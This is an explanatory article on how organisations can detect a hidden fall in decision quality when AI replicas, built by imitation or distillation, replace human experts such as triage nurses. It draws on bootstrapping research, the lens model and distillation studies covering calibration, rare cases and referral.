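# How to detect a hidden fall in quality when AI models replace the human experts they imitate

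## What does it mean for an AI replica to be silently worse than the experts?

Many organisations now use AI models to make decisions that trained people used to make. A clinic may use one to decide which callers should see a doctor the same day, and a retailer may use one to decide which customers get a refund. A model answers at any hour and usually costs far less per case than a nurse or a support agent. But it is harder to tell whether the model decides as well as they did, because the figures managers look at every week can be the same whether it is better, about as good, or worse.

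A *replica* is a model that an organisation builds to make decisions that human experts used to make. For example, software that replaces a clinic's nurses in sorting calls into urgent and routine is a replica. *Silent degradation* is a fall in decision quality that the measures in routine use do not show. The clinic's software might class some heart attacks as indigestion, and the weekly report would not show these errors because it counts only calls answered and minutes waited. Quality can fall even if the model never changes. If the software was worse than the nurses on its first day, quality fell then and will stay lower for years if the software stays the same.

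### Copying the expert and being right

*Fidelity* is how often the replica decides as the expert would have. If the nurses and the software sort the same 100 calls and agree on 92, the software's fidelity is 92%. *Accuracy* is how often the replica or the expert is right by an independent standard. If 88 of the software's 100 answers match what doctors later find, its accuracy is 88%. The two measures diverge when the expert is wrong, because repeating a nurse's mistake raises the replica's fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

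The distinction comes from research on distillation, the training of a cheaper "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity as the share of cases on which the student's top answer matched the teacher's, and separately measured how well the student did on unseen data. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to copy a teacher of the same size and design. As they gave the student more images to copy from, it agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate, because it had started out more accurate than the teacher and a perfect copy cannot outperform the original. With a stronger teacher, made of three networks that pooled their answers, agreement and accuracy rose together. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*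 (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how closely students match their teachers and how well they perform.

Two models can also agree often without either copying the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of two independent models, one right 75% of the time and the other 95%. They must agree on at least 70% of cases because both are usually right.

People often report fidelity to the experts as accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems in public services, defines "correctness" as agreement with labels that human coders assigned, and warns that some of those labels may be wrong. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an automated judge that imitates experts who grade information sources. The judge's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system applies a label wrongly or fails to apply one it should have, was 0.81 for sorting sources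 into six types and 0.97 for a yes-or-no question about state control. The judge imitated the experts well, but the answer key was their consensus, so any mistake they shared counted as correct.

The answer key is called a *reference standard*, meaning whatever is taken as the right answer when scoring decisions. For the clinic's calls, it could be the diagnosis a month later, or the verdict of three senior doctors who listen to the recordings. The term comes from medical testing. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the "best available method" for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for one that is free of error. The guidelines also note that a test's accuracy varies with the setting and the patients. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies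 using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends this framework to AI with 18 new or modified items.

A panel of experts is a weak reference standard when its members disagree. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), an expert can score high almost only when the right answers are fairly certain, and when they are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. We therefore learn very little about a replica's quality when it ties with the experts or loses to them on such cases.

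### Four comparisons

People often call a replica "good" or "worse" without saying what they are comparing it with. There are at least four possible comparisons. A developer can compare the replica with a test set, a fixed collection of old cases with known answers. An operator can compare it with its own past performance, or with real outcomes, meaning what later happened to the people it decided about. Someone can also compare it with the experts, judging both on the same cases by the same reference standard.

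Much of the research on monitoring concerns the model's own past. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define degradation as reduced effectiveness in real use compared with performance in the model's initial training or testing. Where right answers are available, their rule for detecting it is, in slightly simplified notation:

m(model, recent cases) < m(model, validation cases) − δ

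Here m is a performance measure such as accuracy, the validation cases are the baseline, and δ is the drop that the operator will tolerate. Both sides measure the same model, so the rule never triggers if the model began below the experts and stayed at that level. Comparing the model with the experts requires a different right-hand side, m(experts, recent cases), but nobody collects that number once the experts have stopped deciding.

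In a hypothetical clinic, 1,000 people call each month, and later diagnoses confirm that 100 of them needed a doctor that day. The clinic has 200 same-day appointments. The AI replica gives 90 of these to people who need one and 110 to people who don't. It puts the other 800 callers, including ten urgent ones, in the routine queue. The nurses it replaced would have given 95 of the same 200 appointments to urgent callers and missed five.

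| Comparison | The clinic's requirement | The replica's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a test set | Catch at least 85% of urgent calls in a file of old calls | 90% | Pass |
| With its own past | Stay within 3 points of its score at launch | 90% at launch, 90% a year later | Pass |
| With real outcomes | At most 2% of callers in the routine queue turn out to be urgent | 10 of 800, or 1.25% | Pass |
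| With the experts | Miss no more urgent callers than the nurses would | 10 missed, against 5 | Fail |

The replica misses twice as many urgent callers as the nurses would, an extra 60 people a year. Yet overall accuracy barely changes, from 89% for the nurses to 88% for the replica. The rate of agreement would not show whether the replica is worse either, because at those accuracies it and the nurses could agree on anywhere from 77% to 99% of calls, depending on how many mistakes they share.

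The clinic set its requirements too low. If it had based its limit for the routine queue on the nurses' own record (5 in 800, about 0.6%), the replica would have failed that check as well. But the clinic can set such a limit only if somebody measured the nurses before they left, and the limit is valid only while the calls remain of the same kind. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists setting baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. One participant asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all.

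If the two sets of figures were swapped, so that the replica caught 95 urgent callers and the nurses 90, the replica would still pass the first three checks, and the clinic would have improved its care without knowing it. Failing the fourth check doesn't show that the clinic was wrong to switch. The clinic might accept five more missed cases a month in return for a line that answers at night, when no nurse was on duty, but it can only weigh the two if it knows about the missed cases.

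### Three ways of replacing experts

In full substitution, the replica decides every case and the experts leave the process. In partial substitution, the replica decides the easy cases and passes the rest to people. In nominal sign-off, the replica decides and a person approves the result without really examining it.

The case for the partial form is strong, at least in theory. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The error rate was roughly 5.5% when doctors took every case, about 4% when an algorithm did, and about 3.5% under the best division of cases between them. The algorithm's errors were unevenly spread. It made none on roughly 40% of the images and far more than its average on a small group. Giving that group to doctors removed some of the errors. Giving the easy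 images to the algorithm also freed the doctors' time, so that several of them could look at each hard one.

The gain from partial substitution depends on knowing which cases are hard. Raghu and colleagues had to estimate the algorithm's and the doctors' likely error on each image, and they had several doctors' judgments of each one to work with. If a replica is confident and wrong, the case never reaches a person. *Beyond accuracy* makes a similar point about public services, where even competent reviewers' oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them. Partial substitution also makes later comparisons harder to interpret, because people now see only the hard cases and their error rate will look bad beside that of a replica handling the easy ones.

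Nominal sign-off is the hardest of the three to recognise from outside, because the records show a human decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to define meaningful human involvement in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision without such involvement is solely automated, and the involvement must be "not just a token gesture". The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks do not satisfy it, though random checks may still be a good way to measure quality.

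An employee who approves several hundred recommendations a day can hardly meet that description, so for decision quality the arrangement amounts to full substitution. It also makes the agreement rate misleading, because a reviewer who approves everything agrees with the replica nearly 100% of the time, which looks like excellent fidelity.

### How much a replica learns from experts

Deployed AI replicas vary a good deal in how closely they copy experts. Developers train some directly on experts' past decisions. Others are general language models that follow an organisation's written instructions, such as a refund policy and a few sample replies. Still others are hand-written rules. The ICO guidance treats the simplest rules as human decisions that the software only applies, such as when a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept.

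Some systems combine these methods. *Trace2Policy* (2026) turns records of what experts did into explicit rules, then refines the rules over several rounds. Language models averaged 78.9% accuracy with the refined rules, against about 70% for three approaches without refinement. However, the first draft of the rules lowered the accuracy of strong models by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with giving them no rules, while it raised that of a weaker model by almost 23 points. The researchers attribute this to models deferring to explicit rules even where their own reasoning is better.

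So it matters where a system's standard for a good decision came from. A model trained on past decisions can inherit the experts' mistakes along with their skill. An instructed model works from the written policy, but experienced staff may have departed from that policy for good reasons that nobody wrote down. Hand-written rules cover only the situations that the people who wrote them foresaw. Nobody may ever have measured fidelity for instructed models or hand-written rules, because they weren't built to copy a particular person's decisions.

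### What keeps a decline hidden

Four conditions can hide a fall in quality. The first is outcome delay. The clinic may wait months to learn whether a caller in the routine queue was seriously ill. The second is what statisticians call selective labels, where the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If the replica refuses a refund and the customer goes elsewhere, the retailer does not find out that the claim was good. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), quoted in the NIST report, warns that right answers after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". It also cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, though that figure does not measure how many of the tools got worse.

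The third condition is that the experts no longer make the decisions. While nurses and software both take calls, a disagreement between them at least gives people a reason to check. After the nurses leave, an odd decision by the software doesn't stand out, because there is no nurse's decision to compare it with.

The fourth is that measures of volume or cost stand in for quality. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe named two traps, Goodhart's law (a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target) and the streetlight effect (people search where data are easy to get). Customer surveys may not fix this, since participants expected most people to ignore them and mainly unhappy customers to reply. A call centre can count closed calls every hour, but the count includes customers who gave up as well as those who got the right answer.

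## When is a model of an expert worse than the expert, and when is it better?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have built simple models of clinicians, loan officers and other experts, and the models' judgments have often been better than those of the people they copied.

In *judgmental bootstrapping*, researchers ask an expert to judge a set of cases, then fit an equation that predicts those judgments from the recorded facts of each case. They then use the equation in place of the expert on new cases. Fitting it requires only the expert's judgments, not the right answers, so a bootstrapping model is an early and very simple kind of replica.

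### Models that beat their own experts

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients looked from their personality-test profiles. Each profile consisted of 11 scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings by multiplying each score by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the typical model's had 0.31. The gain was small and both correlations were low, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in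 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored or ill, and may judge the same case differently on different days. The equation keeps a psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores but removes these fluctuations. The result for the pooled judgment of all 29 psychologists supports this explanation. The pooled judgment scored 0.35 and a model of it only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already cancelled most of the random variation. An equation fitted directly to the diagnoses scored 0.46, so where the right answers are available, fitting a model to them is better than copying experts.

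*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared models of judges with even cruder equations. Some used random weights and fixed only the direction of each variable in advance, so that a better test score, for instance, counted in an applicant's favour. Others weighted every variable equally. The figures are average correlations with the right answer.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
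|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the models of the judges every time, so the judges' particular weights can't explain why the models did well. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding the facts that matter but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation using the features they had recorded did predict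 survival. The equation could therefore have replaced the doctors' overall ratings, but someone would still have had to examine the biopsies.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, with 532 experts and 578 novices. It left out studies that gave judges feedback on their accuracy, on the grounds that people seldom get it in real life. On average, the model's correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher than the judge's. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the models may have no advantage over experts. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of 31 studies raised the average gain to 0.23, and the gain was no longer smaller for experts.

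According to the paper's text, the model won 42 of the 52 tasks, but the task-by-task results show 35 wins, 6 ties and 11 losses. Of the 32 tasks classed as expert, the model won 19, tied 5 and lost 8. Its biggest losses to experts, 0.17 and 0.14, were to clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests, although the model won by 0.05 in another study of the same task. Models also lost to agency managers choosing life-insurance salesmen (by 0.08), to polygraph interpreters judging who was lying (0.06) and to general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant (0.05). These tasks have no obvious common feature, and Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the field of work predicts whether a model will win.

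Some models may do worse than their experts because of how the researcher built them. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. After Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated.

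The effect also appears in *Improving out-of-population prediction* (2025), in which Hardy, Zhang and colleagues asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in various cities for each month. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates for a city. Among people who worked without help, the average error was about 16°F, and the curves reduced it by 0.75°F. The gain was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, where people made the biggest errors, and there was no clear gain for American cities. The participants were not experts, but the pattern suggests that a model adds little where people already judge fairly well.

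### The lens model equation

Whether a model beats its expert depends on what the model leaves out. The lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes this precise. It treats the expert's judgment and the true outcome as two things that can each be predicted from the same recorded facts, or "cues". The equation is:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_s²)·√(1−R_e²)

- r_a is the expert's achievement, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the true outcomes.
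- R_e is the predictability of the outcome, meaning how closely the best linear equation can match it using the cues.
- R_s is how closely a linear equation can match the expert's judgments using the same cues. Researchers usually call it consistency.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two equations. It is high when the expert weighs the cues roughly as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers: the part of the expert's judgments that the first equation misses and the part of the outcome that the second misses.

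If the linear model of the expert replaces the expert, its score is G·R_e. The factor R_s disappears because the model applies the expert's weights the same way every time, and this raises the score. But the second term also disappears, which contained everything useful the expert did that a linear equation of the cues could not express.

Suppose G is 0.9, R_e is 0.7 and R_s is 0.8. The model scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The expert's first term is 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.50. The two square roots are 0.60 and 0.71, so the expert's second term is about 0.43 × C. The expert's total is about 0.55 when C is 0.1, which is below the model's score, and about 0.72 when C is 0.5, which is above it. The two scores are equal when C is about 0.29.

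Goldberg's psychologists fit this account well. On their average figures, the typical psychologist needed a C above roughly 0.13 to beat the model, but C was 0.08. The pooled judgment of all 29 needed a C above only about 0.09, because there was less inconsistency for the model to remove. Its C was 0.13, so it beat the model.

R_s also measures fidelity, but as a correlation between model and expert instead of a rate of agreement. A value of 0.8 shows that the model fails to reproduce part of the expert's judgment, but that part could be noise or knowledge. Finding out which requires C, and calculating C requires the true outcomes.

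Past research suggests that C is usually small. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) analysed 259 task settings from 78 papers and found an average C of 0.05. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55 and that of the models of them 0.64. However, many experimental papers gave no value for C, and the analysis treated those values as zero. C averaged 0.03 when the experimenter gave judges the cues and 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. A nurse on the telephone, who decides what to ask, is closer to the second situation. A typical laboratory study gives the person and the model the same numbers, which removes one of the main advantages an expert has at work.

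### Broken legs

The leftover that C measures can contain two kinds of knowledge. First, the expert may combine the recorded facts in a way that a linear equation can't but a more flexible model can learn, for example by treating a slight fever as serious only in patients with weak immune systems. Second, the expert may know something that isn't in the record, and no model, however large, can learn it from the record.

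An expert can do better than a model when the expert has a decisive fact that the model lacks. Researchers call this a "broken-leg case", after the standard example from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which has no input for broken legs. In the clinic from the previous section, a caller might describe mild indigestion while struggling for breath. A nurse would hear the caller's breathing, but software that works from a transcript would not have that information.

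These facts matter enormously when they occur, but they may have little effect on average accuracy. If one call in 200 contains such a fact and the software gets all of those calls wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. The software could easily make up that loss by being more consistent on the other 199. The clinic would then have a replica more accurate overall than its nurses but more dangerous for callers whose calls contain such a fact.

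Experts can also mistake an ordinary case for a broken leg, which weakens the argument. In several of the studies Meehl reviewed, the clinicians had more information than the equation used, and the equation still did at least as well. Extra information helps only if the expert can tell which facts justify departing from the usual rule. People may also judge a formula too harshly for missing a broken leg. Dawes recalls that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors", although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had done better.

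### Testing whether experts know something extra

An organisation can check its own records for signs that its experts use information a model would not have. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this. It requires past cases with the inputs available to a model, the expert's decision and the eventual outcome. The steps are:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
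2. Count the experts' errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, so that each patient has the decision the expert made about the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The researchers did so 1,000 times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones.

Suppose two patients have the same inputs, and the doctor admits the first and sends the second home. If the doctor used only those inputs, the difference between the decisions is noise, and swapping them is as likely to help as to hurt. But if the first patient later needs emergency treatment and the second recovers at home, swapping the decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. If this happens in many more pairs than those where swapping would correct two errors, the doctor must have been using something outside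 the inputs. The test's null hypothesis is that decision and outcome are independent given the inputs.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, makes a similar assessment from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers formed 1,808 pairs of patients, all but 265 of which matched exactly on the nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased the errors in 66 pairs and reduced them in 4. Chance would produce such a result less than one time in a thousand.

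Yet the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return after being sent home. They were right 55% of the time and caught 99% of the patients who needed admission. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98%. A stricter rule, which admitted only patients with scores above 7, had the highest accuracy at 79%, but few hospitals would choose it because it missed more than a quarter of those who needed admission.

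A model can beat the experts on average even though they use information it lacks. An algorithm restricted to those nine facts could not capture everything the doctors used, though one with more inputs might. The researchers mention blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. They did not establish that this was what the doctors had noticed. A hospital could add the missing information to the model's inputs, or keep a doctor's opinion as one of them.

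The test detects extra information, but a tiny p-value doesn't show that the information is very useful. In 1,738 of the 1,808 pairs, a swap made no difference. The method also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome, which is doubtful whenever admission leads to treatment that prevents harm. It works poorly when a model has many inputs, because very few cases then match.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, avoid the matching problem by grouping cases that no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. They then check whether the expert's decisions still predict outcomes within each group. On the hospital data they used small decision trees, which sort patients by at most three successive questions. The trees produced seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still added information. This finding is weaker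 than the one from exact matches, because a larger model might separate patients that a small tree can't.

Both methods need detailed records of the experts' decisions, either from before the switch or from a period when the experts and the replica both judge cases.

### From equations to language models

The bootstrapping studies above used regression equations, and their results apply only partly to language models. The point about missing information applies fully. The lens model equation still holds if we replace the two linear equations with the best possible predictions, of any form, from the same inputs. Those predictions already capture any useful combination of the recorded facts, so C reflects only information from outside them. A better model can't recover that information unless someone adds it to the inputs.

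However, a language model should lose less of the information in a given file than a linear equation does, because it can pick up exceptions and interactions between facts, and it can read free text. If a nurse has written "short of breath" in the notes, a language model that receives those notes can use that fact. The losses that researchers found with linear models may therefore be smaller with language models, except where the training method itself causes the model to miss something.

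The gain from consistency is less certain with a language model than with a linear equation, which always gives the same answer to the same case. A language model may answer differently on a second run, or when someone describes the same symptoms in other words, and its own random errors then replace some of the expert's. Operators can measure this inconsistency by submitting the same cases several times with small changes in wording. Averaging several answers should reduce it, much as pooling judgments did for Goldberg's psychologists.

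A linear model outperforms its expert partly because it is too simple to reproduce the expert's lapses, but a flexible model that imitates one person very closely could learn some of them. Training on many experts' decisions is safer because their individual lapses tend to cancel out, though any mistakes they share remain.

This research applies less directly to language models that follow written instructions. The nearest parallel is Dawes's equal weights, which suggest that a sensible rule applied consistently can beat experienced people without copying any of them. That is most plausible for a task like a refund request, where the order record and the written policy contain nearly everything that matters. It is much less plausible for a telephone call in which the nurse decides what to ask next and listens to the caller's breathing.

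## What does a cheaper model lose when it learns by imitation?

A model that learns by imitation can match its teacher's overall score and still be worse in ways the score doesn't measure. It may handle rare cases badly, or be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so that hard cases are never flagged for a person to review. These losses aren't inevitable, and some models do better than their teachers, but ordinary training does little to prevent such losses.

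### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects a large set of cases, records the teacher's output for each one, and adjusts the student until its outputs are close to the teacher's. If the teacher is another model, its output can be a full set of probabilities, such as 70% urgent and 30% routine for a particular call. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives the standard objective, which the student's training makes as small as possible:

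loss = Σ KL(teacher's probabilities for case x ‖ student's probabilities for case x), summed over all training cases x

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. If the student gave 90% and 10% for the call above, the divergence would be about 0.15.

A human expert usually records only a decision. The clinic's records show that a nurse marked a call as urgent, but not whether the nurse was certain or nearly chose routine. The student is trained to minimise −log(the probability it gives to the nurse's decision). If nurses marked 70 of 100 very similar calls as urgent, the student may learn to answer "70% urgent". That figure is how often the nurses chose urgent, which may differ from the share of callers who needed a doctor.

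A small student model can't match its teacher everywhere, and the training objective determines where it falls short. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) gives a toy example with two tasks, in which training on experts' examples favours a student that solves neither task over one that solves both. The KL loss heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the experts did, so a student that spreads probability over all their actions can score better than one that chooses a single good method.

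Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes distillation as a "lossy projection". A projection is like a shadow: a ball and a cylinder can both cast a round one. Two models can likewise give the same answers on a test and differ in everything that the test leaves out. In Wang's notation, Φ(M, x) lists the relevant facts about how model M handles case x, such as its answer, its confidence and the evidence it used. P keeps only the items that the developer trains on or tests. Distillation aims for

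P Φ(student, x) ≈ P Φ(teacher, x)

but this doesn't imply that Φ(student, x) ≈ Φ(teacher, x). Wang calls differences in the other items "off-metric losses". To measure one, a tester needs cases on which that particular property matters.

Wang bases the paper's argument on other people's experiments. One, on models of program code, found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed. Wang also accepts that a difference from the teacher can be an improvement, for example if the student is less overconfident.

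### Rare cases

Suppose that 97% of an expert's cases are common and 3% are rare. The expert is right on 95% of the common cases and 90% of the rare ones. The replica is right on 96% and 60%. In 10,000 cases, they make the following errors:

| Cases | Number | Expert's errors | Replica's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,700 | 485 | 388 |
| Rare | 300 | 30 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 515 | 508 |

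Overall accuracy is about 94.9% for both. The replica makes seven fewer errors in total, but four times as many on rare cases. Common cases are 32 times as numerous, so a gain of one percentage point on them can hide a drop of 30 points on rare ones. The same applies during training. The training loss is a sum over all cases, so a small student may reduce it more by slightly improving its answers to common cases than by learning the rare ones. How much this matters depends on what the rare cases are. They could be heart attacks with unusual symptoms, or refund requests for a product that the retailer no longer sells.

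Differences in real tests can be much smaller. *SiNGER* (2025) compares a large image model with a small one on photographs of plants and animals. On common classes, the large model was right on 74% of images and the small model on 48%, a gap of 26 points. On rare classes, they were right on 61% and 32%, a gap of 29 points. Distillation did not reliably help with the rare classes. The teacher was especially uncertain about them, and a student trained to copy it sometimes did worse than the same small model trained without a teacher.

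Developers can reduce this problem by correcting for the teacher's bias towards common classes. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) presents a method that does this and improves results both on rare classes and overall. A replica could also beat individual nurses on rare cases, because it can learn from hundreds of nurses' records, while each nurse may have seen only a few such callers. This works only if the nurses usually judged those callers correctly.

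### Confidence

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Calibration matters in partial substitution because operators often use a replica's confidence to decide which cases a person should see.

Student models can inherit a teacher's overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher's average confidence on a set of algebra problems was 74.5%, but it got 44.7% of them right. A student trained on its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. Another student, trained instead on the probabilities of a small classifier that had learned to predict answers from the teacher's internal activity, was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate.

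Overconfidence may also come from information that the teacher has and the student lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines methods in which the teacher is the same model as the student but gets extra help, such as a worked solution. On science questions, one method raised a model's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its average stated confidence from 0.90 to 0.97. Zhang and colleagues argue that the teacher has good reason to be sure because it has seen the solution, while the student learns to sound equally sure without seeing it. A replica trained on nurses' notes could likewise learn unjustified certainty if the nurses had heard the caller's breathing and the replica had only their notes.

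However, the model in this experiment was badly overconfident before distillation. Distillation reduced the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 59 points to 48, and the gap narrowed in all eight combinations of model, task and method in the main comparison. The paper also offers a fix, in which the student attempts each question several times and the researchers replace the confidence statement in its training text with the share of attempts that were right. With this change, average confidence on the science questions fell to 0.38, about 12 points below accuracy, so the model became somewhat underconfident.

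Other methods preserve or improve calibration. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes students that roughly matched their teachers' accuracy and calibration when sorting texts into categories. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), training on blends of images partly corrected an overconfident teacher's errors. Much less is known about agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no paper that tested whether a distilled agent's confidence in completing a whole task was well calibrated.

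### Knowing when to refer a case

Calibration can determine whether the replica in the rare-case example is dangerous or an improvement. Suppose the operator sends a case to the expert whenever the replica's confidence is below 80%. If the replica is 95% confident on every case, none of its 120 errors on rare cases reaches the expert. If its confidence on rare cases is close to its true accuracy of 60%, all 300 rare cases go to the expert, who gets 30 wrong. Together, the replica and the expert then make 418 errors, fewer than the 515 the expert would make alone.

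Copying the nurse's referrals would not be enough, because a weaker replica should also refer calls that the nurse could handle but it can't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly argues that confidence estimates fitted to a teacher are too optimistic in situations that the teacher can handle and the student can't. The records may also omit some referrals. If a nurse asked a colleague before deciding, the file may show only the decision, and a replica trained on it would learn to decide such calls alone.

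Wang recommends testing assistants in high-risk fields on referral in ambiguous and incomplete cases. The paper does not measure how much distillation harms referral.

### Use of evidence

A replica can also reach the right answer without using the evidence an expert would check. Suppose calls about minor bruising are nearly always routine. The replica could learn to put them all in the routine queue and ignore the medication list, which a nurse would check for blood thinners. Its accuracy would be high, but most of its errors would involve callers who take those drugs.

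For systems that search documents before answering, Wang suggests checking which documents the student selects, whether its citations support its answer, and whether it declines to answer when evidence is missing. A simple test for other replicas is to add or remove a decisive fact, such as the blood-thinning drug, and see whether the decision changes.

### Copying style without knowledge

People may also overrate a student model because it writes like its teacher. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new requests without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

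Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. But the model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the share of the model's answers that also contained one rose from 13% to 81%. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The researchers also used GPT-4, a stronger model, as a judge. Its ratings showed much the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, so replacing the human judges with a model would not have solved the problem.

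Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 examples that resembled the factual questions, it scored 27, closing nearly two thirds of the original gap. A replica that handles only refund requests is more like this narrow experiment than the broad one.

The models in this experiment are now old, and later work shows that distillation can transfer ability as well as style. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distillation improved the average performance of models with under a billion parameters by up to 10% compared with ordinary training on the same kind of task, but the gain was only about 1.3% for models with 7 billion. A teacher that had not trained on the task could also reduce a student's performance by up to 40%, and one 1.5-billion-parameter student learned more from a 7-billion-parameter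 teacher than from one twice that size. On two of six sets of mathematics problems, students that agreed more with their teachers tended to score lower, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.37.

### When the teacher is wrong

Imitation can smooth out a teacher's random errors, but not an error that the teacher makes consistently. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a mathematical model with a true answer t₀, a teacher's answer t and a student's answer s. The teacher can't represent one of the factors that determine the true answer. They compare two errors:

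- imitation error = ½ × the average of (t − s)²
- true error = ½ × the average of (t₀ − s)²

They prove that as the missing factor becomes more important, the true error rises while the imitation error stays the same. If the clinic's nurses had never learned that a heart attack can cause pain only in the jaw, more training on their decisions would not help the software catch such cases. The clinic would need a better teacher, or records of what happened to the callers.

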